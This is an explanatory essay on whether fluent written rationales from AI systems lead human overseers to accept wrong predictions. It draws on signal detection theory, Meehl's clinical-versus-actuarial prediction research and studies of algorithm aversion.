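# Do fluent rationales lead human overseers to accept worse AI predictions?

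## How can a rationale change what an overseer accepts?

AI systems now advise people on matters from medical diagnosis to bail, and many give written reasons for their predictions. A person usually decides whether to accept the system's recommendation. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world ask for human oversight where the stakes are high, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on the person reliably detecting the system's errors. A written reason might make those errors easier or harder to detect, and experiments disagree on which.

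Suppose a language model forecasts in early December that flu admissions will pass last winter's peak before the end of January. An analyst at a regional health authority has to accept or reject the forecast, which comes with a paragraph of reasons: vaccination is down, the dominant strain hit older people hard two winters ago, and the first clusters came early. The authority will open extra beds if she accepts it and plan for an ordinary winter if she rejects it. She has twenty minutes to decide, and nobody will know until January whether the forecast was right.

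The analyst is the overseer, the person who decides whether to accept, change or reject an AI system's prediction. A "prediction" here is any answer that someone can later score as right or wrong, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or the solution to a maths problem. The paragraph is a rationale, a text offered as the reason for a prediction, whether the model wrote it before or after settling on the answer. It may not report what actually produced the forecast. Its fluency is how easy it is to read and follow, which doesn't depend on whether it is true. The sentence about vaccination would be just as easy to read if vaccination were actually up.

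The analyst over-relies on the AI by accepting a wrong prediction and under-relies on it by rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the terms this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, but they found that researchers have not settled on one way of counting. Some count every case in which a person's final answer matches the AI's wrong answer. Others count only the cases in which the person first had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one, which yields much smaller numbers for the same behaviour.

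### Two ways of accepting worse predictions

A rationale can lead an overseer to accept more of a given system's wrong predictions. For example, an analyst might reject a wrong forecast if she saw only the word "yes", but accept it after reading a paragraph that argues for it.

A rationale can also lead people to prefer a less accurate system because it writes better reasons. Suppose the authority can choose between a model that is right 85% of the time and prints only "yes" or "no", and a model that is right 75% of the time and writes well. An overseer who accepts half of all wrong forecasts will accept 7.5 errors per hundred forecasts from the first model and 12.5 from the second. She accepts more errors from the second because it makes more, even though she is just as good at judging each forecast. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with the help of AI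 systems, gives some reason to expect people to choose the less accurate model. It found that the features of an explanation that predicted a right answer differed from the features that people trusted. Anyone who chooses a system by its explanations is therefore relying partly on the wrong features.

Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the other. An experiment that shows people the same predictions with and without rationales measures how rationales affect their response to individual predictions. To learn whether well-written rationales lead people to choose a poor predictor, an experimenter has to let them choose between predictors.

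### When a rationale helps

The flu question has two possible answers, which makes the arithmetic short. Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. The overseer accepts a share h of the right predictions (the correct acceptance rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). Accepting a right prediction gives a right final answer, and this happens in p·h of all cases. Rejecting a wrong prediction also gives a right final answer, because only one other option remains, and this happens in (1 − p)(1 − f) of all cases. The overseer and the AI together are therefore right at the rate

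accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f).

If a rationale raises h by Δh and f by Δf, accuracy changes by p·Δh − (1 − p)·Δf. The rationale helps only if

p·Δh > (1 − p)·Δf.

So a rationale that makes people accept more wrong predictions can still help if it also makes them accept enough additional right ones. How many are enough depends on how often the AI is right.

In an invented example, an analyst accepts 80% of right forecasts and 50% of wrong ones when she sees no rationale, and 90% and 67% when she sees a polished one. If the model is right 90% of the time, the rationale raises the accuracy of her decisions to accept or reject from 77% to 84.3%. If the model is right half the time, the rationale lowers it from 65% to 61.5%. The same change in her acceptance rates helps when the model is right more than about 63% of the time and hurts when it is right less often.

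The starting rates in this example are close to what people actually do. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets on two-option tasks, from skin cancer to deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. If people also kept every answer the AI confirmed, as Berger and colleagues assume, the rates over all cases are about h = 0.82 and f = 0.55.

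In the favourable half of the invented case, where p = 0.9, the model alone scores 0.90 and the analyst lowers that to 0.77. The rationale helps there mostly by stopping her from overriding the model. The formula gives equal weight to accepting a wrong forecast and rejecting a right one, but an authority that runs out of beds may suffer far more than one with empty beds. If the first error is more than about five times as harmful as the second, the polished rationale does more harm than good even at p = 0.9.

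The formula also connects the two failures, because the choice of predictor matters more when overseers accept predictions more readily. If an organisation gives up one percentage point of AI accuracy for better prose, and h and f stay fixed, the pair's accuracy falls by h + f − 1 points. That is 0.3 of a point for the analyst without a rationale, 0.57 with the polished one, and a full point for an overseer who accepts everything.

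In tasks with more than two options, an overseer who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a person picks a missing panel from eight candidates, so anyone who rejects the AI's choice still has seven to choose from. For such tasks, the error recovery rate replaces 1 − f. It is the share of the AI's wrong predictions that the overseer corrects to the right answer. The study also used questions from the American law school admission test, with AI accuracy fixed at 60%. People who saw a rationale written by a language model accepted 89.2% of the right answers and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, which matches their measured accuracy of 0.725 (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475). People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% and recovered from 27.5%, for an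 accuracy of 0.485. When a rationale raises both rates, as it did there, it helps at any level of AI accuracy. When it raises h but lowers recovery, there is again a trade-off that depends on the AI's accuracy.

### A lower threshold or better discrimination

The break-even condition determines whether a rationale helped. To find out how, researchers use signal detection theory, which models how people distinguish a signal from noise. Each prediction, together with its rationale, convinces the overseer to some degree. Correct predictions convince her more on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves of equal width. She accepts any prediction that convinces her more than a certain amount, called her acceptance threshold.

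Two numbers describe her, and both follow from h and f:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)]/2

Here z converts a rate into a distance along the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first number, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, how well she tells right predictions from wrong ones, and at d′ = 0 she accepts both equally often. The second, c, locates her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting, a positive c that she leans towards rejecting. (Some researchers treat the AI's error as the signal to detect. That reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.)

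In the invented case, the polished rationale only changes the analyst's threshold for accepting forecasts. A checkable rationale would name the vaccination figure and its source, so she could look it up and would sometimes find that it is wrong. Suppose that with this rationale she again accepts 90% of right forecasts, but now only 33% of wrong ones. In the table, "agreement" is the share of all forecasts she accepts.

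| | h | f | d′ | c | Accuracy at p = 0.9 | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Agreement at p = 0.9 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.770 | 0.650 | 0.770 | 0.650 |
| Polished rationale | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.84 | −0.86 | 0.843 | 0.615 | 0.877 | 0.785 |
| Checkable rationale | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.72 | −0.42 | 0.877 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.615 |

The polished rationale changes c but not d′, while the checkable one doubles d′ without changing c. If fluent prose makes every forecast, right or wrong, look more convincing by the same amount, h and f change exactly as they would if the analyst had become less strict. Acceptance rates can't distinguish between these two explanations, but the pair's accuracy is the same under both.

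A label alone can produce something close to a pure threshold shift. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, people judged answers labeled either "ChatGPT" or "Computer". They accepted 51.1% of right answers under the ChatGPT label and 47.4% under the Computer label. For tempting wrong answers, the rates were 54.2% and 50.3%. Discrimination stayed at about zero. The shift in the threshold, c, was small and not statistically significant, so the result illustrates a threshold shift more than it proves one.

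A rationale can also make an overseer stricter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models the overseer's job and showed them recommendations with increasingly detailed accounts of how an assistant had checked its work. The models still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible one wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed one. People may not react like this, but the result shows that longer rationales do not always increase acceptance.

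In real data, d′ and c often change at the same time. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to hard science and maths problems, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", but by the formulas, d′ was 0.16 without the explanation and 0.44 with it, while c was −0.18 without it and −0.42 with it. On these figures, the explanation made people readier to accept answers and somewhat better at telling right from wrong. With 25 people in each group, neither change is certain.

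Which cases a study includes can reverse its conclusion. Berger and colleagues look only at cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. They find a positive c and describe people as conservative in taking advice. Over all cases, the rates worked out above give a c of about −0.5, which looks like a readiness to accept. The behaviour is the same, but the second count also includes all the cases in which the person already held the AI's answer.

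The best threshold for accepting a prediction depends on the model's accuracy, p, and the relative costs of the two kinds of error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule. Applied to an overseer, it means accepting when the evidence favours "right" over "wrong" by a factor of more than (1 − p)/p, multiplied by the cost of accepting a wrong prediction relative to the cost of rejecting a right one. At p = 0.5 and equal costs, the best c is 0. At p = 0.9 and equal costs, an overseer with the analyst's d′ of 0.84 should accept practically everything, and the pair still scores barely above the model's own 0.90. If a wrong acceptance costs nine times as much as a wrong rejection, the best c at p = 0.9 is again 0. A rationale that lowers the threshold can therefore correct an overseer who was too strict, or make one whose threshold was about right too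 lenient. Better discrimination doesn't carry this risk, as long as the overseer sets her threshold sensibly.

### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the AI's answers they reject. In the invented case, agreement is misleading. At p = 0.5, the polished rationale raises agreement from 65% to 78.5% and the checkable one lowers it to 61.5%, so a developer who tuned rationales for agreement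 would keep the polished one even though it does harm.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the loss into two parts. It compares the real overseer with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but in the best cases. The difference between their results is the loss from poor discrimination. The loss from a badly set threshold is the further gain the ideal overseer could make by following the AI more or less often.

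Ratings of trust have a similar weakness, because people who trust an AI more tend to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with and without AI advice. Those who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39), as would be expected if they had a lower threshold for accepting advice.

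A rationale can also make overseers more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues showed people an AI's answer to a puzzle, then an explanation. The explanation raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rated 83% of the explanations that argued only for the AI's answer as helpful, a higher share than for any other kind of explanation. The group that read these explanations also accepted the largest share of wrong answers.

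## What does research on clinical and actuarial prediction show?

The flu analyst combines in her head the model's forecast, the paragraph that came with it and whatever else she knows. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, called this clinical prediction. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he asked whether it is more accurate than actuarial prediction, in which a fixed rule derived from past cases combines the same evidence.

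Meehl separated collecting evidence from combining it. A psychiatrist may be the only person who can tell that a patient is hostile or confused, and a formula can use the psychiatrist's rating as one of its inputs. The dispute is about the second step, combining ratings, test scores and life history into one prediction. Meehl also limited himself to questions with a short list of possible answers, as Recht points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

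In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, giving 0 or 1 for each and adding them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. According to Recht, Burgess also compared his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time about men they thought unlikely to violate parole, and 30% and 51% of the time about men they thought likely to violate it. Using a cutoff of ten factors, Burgess was right 86% of the time about the first group he predicted and 51% about the second. He classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

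### How often formulas do better

By Meehl's later count, about 20 such comparisons existed in 1954, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. By 1989 there were nearly 100, and *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reported the same outcome in virtually every one. It did not calculate an average, but William Grove and colleagues did in 2000 for studies from many fields, and Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues did in 2006 for mental health. The main review for hiring and university admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues.

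| Review | Evidence | Average advantage of the formula | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) | Nearly 100 studies | Not calculated | No separate count | No separate count | Almost never |
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 studies | About 10% more accurate | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 67 studies, 48 comparisons in the strictest sample | 13% more accurate in the strictest sample | 52% | 38% | 10% |
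| Kuncel and colleagues | 25 samples from 17 studies | Correlation of 0.44 against 0.28 for job performance | No count | No count | No count |

Formulas and clinicians often tie, so the summary "formulas beat experts" overstates the gap. Some of the ties may include small advantages for one side, because Grove and colleagues counted any difference below roughly nine or ten percentage points as a tie (Recht gives the cut-off as five). The clinicians' few wins did not cluster in any one field. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to clinicians having more information than the formula.

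A correlation of 0 means that predictions have no linear relation to outcomes, and 1 means a perfect linear relation. Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas' predictions of job performance correlated 0.44 with actual performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' predictions, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information about the applicants. The formulas' advantage was smaller for university grades (0.58 against 0.48) and almost absent for other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree (0.47 against 0.46). Before any correction for overfitting, the formula predicted better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students whose teachers' ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula. Under the strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five kinds of outcome, but the experts did not predict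 better on either.

Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), differences between rules and doctors probably come from different thresholds for calling a result positive. A doctor with a lower threshold sends home fewer sick patients but treats more healthy ones, and the number of correct diagnoses doesn't show whether that is a mistake.

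### Why a fixed rule predicts better

People weigh the same evidence differently from one case to the next. A simple hiring rule, which Neumann et al. (2021) use as an illustration, adds up a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights. Suppose Ana is 0.7 standard deviations above average on the test, 0.3 above on grades and 0.5 above in the interview. Ben is 0.4 below average on the test, 0.2 above on grades and 1.0 above in the interview. The rule gives Ana 1.5 and Ben 0.8. If the recruiter counts every interview double, Ana still comes first, by 2.0 to 1.8. Ben comes first only if the recruiter is charmed by him and doubles his interview rating but not Ana's, which gives him 1.8 to her 1.5.

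The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model makes it possible to say how much this costs. It treats the expert as someone who looks at an outcome through a set of cues, such as test scores. Researchers fit one formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the expert's judgments from the same cues. Four numbers follow:

- E is how well the best formula predicts the outcome.
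- S is how closely the expert sticks to his or her own usual weights.
- G is how well those weights match the best ones.
- C is how far the expert's departures from the usual weights match what the best formula misses.

All four are correlations, and together they give the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcome:

expert = G·E·S + C·√((1 − E²)(1 − S²)).

Now replace the expert with the formula that imitates him or her. It applies the same weights without the inconsistency, and it also loses whatever insight was in the departures:

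model of the expert = G·E.

If C is zero and S is below 1, a model of an expert predicts better than the expert. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, and that models of experts consistently outperform the experts. On the whole, occasionally counting an interview double makes the recruiter's predictions less accurate.

Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) is the best-known demonstration that a formula fitted to a clinician's judgments can outperform the clinician. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments without using the true diagnoses. Most of the formulas diagnosed the patients better than the clinicians did, but the average correlation with the true diagnosis rose only from 0.28 to 0.31.

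In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested "improper" linear models, whose weights were not the best-fitting ones. He tried equal weights and random weights with only the direction fixed, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. The table shows the average correlations between predictions and outcomes for Goldberg's patients and for graduate students' grades.

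| | Psychosis or neurosis | Graduate grades |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Models of the judges | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, right direction | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Best-fitting weights, tested on new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 |

For the grades, equal weights did slightly better than weights estimated from data, because estimates from a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

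The choice of weights matters little. Suppose that the test, grades and interview are uncorrelated and correlate 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with later job performance. The best weights give a correlation of √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.59. Equal weights give (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1)/√3, or 0.52, even though they count the nearly useless interview as heavily as the test. A recruiter whose weights are perfect on average but whose consistency S is 0.75 gets 0.59 × 0.75, or 0.44. To match a model of his own judgments, which would reach 0.59, his departures from his usual weights would need a C of about 0.28, far above what researchers usually find.

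Formulas also outperform experts partly because whoever builds a formula can check it against outcomes and drop the cues that don't help. Most experts don't get this feedback. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out that clinicians often never learn how a case turned out, and that the cases they do hear about are a skewed sample. A parole board, for instance, can see what happens to the prisoners it releases but not what the others would have done if released.

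The expert's knowledge still matters. Even Dawes's random models relied on someone deciding that grades are relevant and that higher grades are better.

### More to read, more confidence

None of these comparisons involved a machine that gives reasons, but two experiments come close because they examined how additional material about a case affects the person judging it.

Stuart Oskamp, in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), gave 32 judges the life history of a man named Joseph Kidd in four instalments. Eight of the judges were practising clinical psychologists and the rest were students. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 five-option questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes and stated how confident they were. Guessing would get 20% right. After the first short paragraph, the judges were right 26% of the time and expected to be right 33% of the time.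 After the last instalment, they were right 28% of the time and expected 53%. They changed about 13 of their 25 answers after the second instalment and about 8 after the fourth.

Oskamp's result suggests that the analyst with twenty minutes and a paragraph of reasons may feel surer simply because she has read more. But he used a single case, and accuracy was so close to guessing that the material may not have contained the answers to his questions. If so, his result would not carry over to a rationale that contains useful information.

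In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Dawes and Nathanial Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades for the coming semester. The predictors saw each student's course schedule and past grades, which were a good guide to future grades, and also interviewed one of the students. Some interviewees secretly answered closed questions by a rule that made their answers effectively random. No interviewer noticed, and those who had heard random answers were as confident in their impressions as those who had heard honest ones.

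The interviews also made the predictions worse. Predictions correlated 0.31 with actual grades for students the predictors had met, and 0.61 for students they knew only from written information. Dana and colleagues named two processes, sensemaking and dilution. Sensemaking is the ability to build a coherent account out of almost any answers. In dilution, useless information leads people to give less weight to useful information. Watching a random interview instead of conducting it did little to prevent sensemaking, and in a further study people preferred a random interview to none. In their larger review, Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when their evidence included interviews.

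Dilution matters more for rationales than the confidence effect does. The interviewers could see past grades the whole time, but they still gave the grades less weight after forming a coherent impression of the person. Similarly, an analyst who knows that an AI model is right 75% of the time may stop using that figure after reading its vivid account of this winter's flu strain. However, the interviewers came up with their own accounts, and people may be more suspicious of one they are given.

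### When a person should overrule the formula

Meehl gave the most famous example of an obvious objection to actuarial prediction, which is that a person may know something relevant that the table leaves out. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table.

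Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things. According to Recht, he replied that one can count how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different. If they are right less often than the table, they should stick to the table.

The accuracy formula for two-option predictions gives the size of the hurdle. Rejecting some of an AI's predictions beats accepting all of them only if

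(1 − f)/(1 − h) > p/(1 − p).

The left side is the rate at which the overseer rejects wrong predictions divided by the rate at which she rejects right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she has to reject wrong predictions more than nine times as often as right ones. The flu analyst without a rationale rejected half of the wrong forecasts and a fifth of the right ones, a ratio of 2.5. Her rejections improve on the model only if it is right less than about 71% of the time. A broken leg easily meets this condition, but most of the exceptions people see are less clear-cut. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

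More recently, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for finding cases where human judgment adds something to algorithmic predictions. The method sorts cases into groups whose members cannot be told apart by any algorithm under consideration. If an expert's opinion correlates with the outcome within such a group, the expert has picked up something that the algorithms don't capture. A simple regression on the expert's opinion then reduces the squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between opinion and outcome, apart from a small approximation error. Where the covariance is zero, the regression gives the expert's opinion no weight.

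Alur and colleagues applied this to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms answered "yes" for the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, and the radiologists could partly distinguish the sick patients in this group from the healthy ones. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in the group while recognising 84.0% of the sick ones.

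The radiologists' advantage in this group nearly disappears when measured by the number of correct answers. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so answering "yes" for every patient gives 106 correct answers. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. They score better than the algorithms on a correlation measure that gives zero to anyone who always gives the same answer, and that may be the better measure if correctly ruling out the condition in healthy patients is valuable. The study took the majority view of five other radiologists as the true diagnosis, which may make human readers look more accurate than they are.

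*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a companion study with real outcomes, examined 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians admitted 86% of them, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted only patients above 7 on a standard risk score was right 79% of the time, but it missed 27% of the patients who needed care, against about 1% for the physicians. The physicians had a lower threshold for admission than the rule, a kind of difference that complicates comparisons in medicine. Few hospitals would prefer the rule, even though it was right more often.

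The physicians also knew something that the score did not capture. Within groups of patients that simple decision trees could not separate, physicians' decisions still predicted who would come to harm. Adding their judgment for every patient reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. Their judgment was more useful for particular groups of patients. Alur and colleagues describe a policy that consults the physician in one of seven risk groups and decides the other 86% of cases by rule. Under this policy, the share admitted falls from 77.0% to 53.6% among patients who turned out not to need care, and from 99.7% to 97.4% among those who did. Clinical guidelines recommend at least 99% for the latter group, so even this policy may be too risky to use.

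These results fit Meehl's distinction between collecting and combining information better than a defence of free discretion. The radiologists and physicians contributed information, and a rule determined where it was used. An overseer who may reject any prediction has to work out for herself which of her doubts are informative. A good rationale might help her, for example by listing the information the model used, so that she could see that the broken leg was not included.

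### Does the actuary win by definition?

Recht instead attributes the formulas' success to how Meehl scored predictions. Meehl judged both clinicians and formulas by their average performance, and by that measure the best possible predictor has to be a statistical rule.

Anyone who predicts from the recorded data alone has no basis for treating two cases with identical data differently. The average score across a group of such cases therefore depends only on the prediction, the share of cases in which the event happens, and how hits and misses are scored. Under plain accuracy, the best choice is to predict whatever happens more often. If Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays and nothing distinguishes one Friday from another, always predicting that he will go is right 90% of the time. Someone who picks one Friday in ten on a hunch and predicts that he will stay at home is right 0.9 ×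 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of the time. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of measure fixes the best method in advance.

This argument shows only that some rule will predict at least as well as any expert with the same data, provided that the true frequencies are known. Burgess and Dawes did not know them. They used crude rules with equal or even random weights, and the argument does not guarantee that such rules will beat trained professionals. The rules often did, but that is an empirical finding about human judgment. The argument also covers only the data that the rule and the expert share, so an emergency physician who can see how ill a patient looks may still predict better than a rule without that information.

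Recht's warnings concern problems outside the direct comparisons of clinical and actuarial prediction. A rule that nobody updates gets worse as populations change. People who defer to rules all day may lose the expertise they need to spot a failure. A judge or family doctor may also care about things that can't be seen in averages. These are all reasons for an overseer of an AI system to stay involved, but none of them implies that her corrections will make the predictions more accurate.

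### A formula comes without an argument

The studies in this literature compare how often people and rules predict correctly. None of the main reviews examined the effect of presenting the same prediction with a well-written rather than a badly written rationale. Many people refuse to use a more accurate algorithm, but that is a separate issue because it can happen when there is no written rationale.

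Burgess's table gave each prisoner a total but no argument for it, and anyone who doubted the total could go through the 21 factors and add them up again. A language model makes a prediction and also writes an argument for it. If the model has misread the vaccination figures, its argument may repeat the error in fluent prose. The analyst may then take the agreement between prediction and argument as confirmation, when both come from the same mistake.

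It is also unclear how much of the formulas' advantage carries over to language models. Equal weights worked for Dawes because the rule applied them identically to every case. A language model has no short list of fixed weights that an overseer can inspect, and its answer may change when someone words the question differently. Its accuracy on a given kind of question has to be measured, as Meehl would have measured a clinician's. When no one has measured the flu model's accuracy, the analyst can't follow the advice to trust the table, and the paragraph of reasons may be most of what she has to judge by.

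## Why do people reject better algorithms, and do explanations win them over?

Many people prefer their own judgment to a model's even after seeing measurements of the model's accuracy. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgment over that of an algorithm that is at least as accurate. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) note that some researchers also use the term when the human is more accurate, or when nobody knows which of the two is. In those cases, preferring the human may not be a mistake.

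An overseer with algorithm aversion in the strict sense relies too little on AI. A persuasive rationale could therefore improve her decisions just by making her accept more predictions. How widely this argument applies depends on how common the aversion is and whether explanations reduce it.

### Losing faith after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people act as a business school's admissions officer. They used eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how the applicant would later rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's rank from the same facts. First, some people saw how the model did on 15 applicants, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own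 would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

The model's predictions would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This happened in all four experiments that varied what people saw first, including one in which the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. Two of the experiments used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which the model's errors were about half the size of people's.

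Of the 741 people across the studies who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. That difference was clear in three of the four experiments, including a larger repeat of the fourth.

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. Seeing their own, larger errors hardly changed people's confidence in themselves.

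Unrealistic expectations may be part of why people reject algorithms. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got 2. However, a belief that only humans can be perfect doesn't explain why people turned away from the model after seeing it err. Even those who expected more perfect answers from the model than from themselves were less likely to bet on it if they had seen it err (55%) than if they had not (63%).

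These people chose a predictor for a whole batch of cases, or for a single case they had not yet seen. They could not accept some of the model's predictions and reject others, as the flu analyst can, so the experiments don't measure how often people accept right predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

### A small amount of control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test. They told all participants that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average and asked if they wanted to use it. Some participants had to accept the predictions unchanged, while others could adjust each one within a limit or overrule half of them.

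| Permitted changes | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | Not tested |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to two percentiles worked almost as well as letting them adjust by up to ten. On average, they used only part of this allowance, moving the predictions by 1.3 percentiles when the limit was two and by five when it was ten. Groups that could make changes also predicted more accurately, because more of their members used the model.

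In a third experiment, people who could adjust by up to ten percentiles made smaller errors than those who could adjust as much as they liked, and they were about as satisfied with the process.

Letting people adjust predictions also makes them more willing to use another person's predictions. When Dietvorst and colleagues allowed adjustments of up to five percentiles, the share of people who chose another person's predictions rose from 21% to 41%. For the algorithm, the share rose from 46% to 69%. Nobody in these experiments received a reason for any prediction, so a rationale is not the only way to get people to use a good model. The flu analyst can't slightly adjust a "yes", but she could move a forecast of 70% to 72%, which would do little harm if she were wrong.

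### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported a series of experiments that found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some people read that it came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

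The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and then guesses 153 has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The difference was similar for predictions of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

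The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform didn't avoid it either. Logg and colleagues also repeated that part of the airline study, asking some participants to choose between the algorithm and themselves, and others to choose between the algorithm and another participant. In the first group 66% chose the algorithm, and in the second 88% did. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore people's attachment to their own opinions.

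People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, people gave a weight of 0.34 to advice from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates, and 0.24 to advice from one randomly chosen person. Logg and colleagues calculate that weights of 1 and 0.5 would have been most accurate, so people underweighted the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

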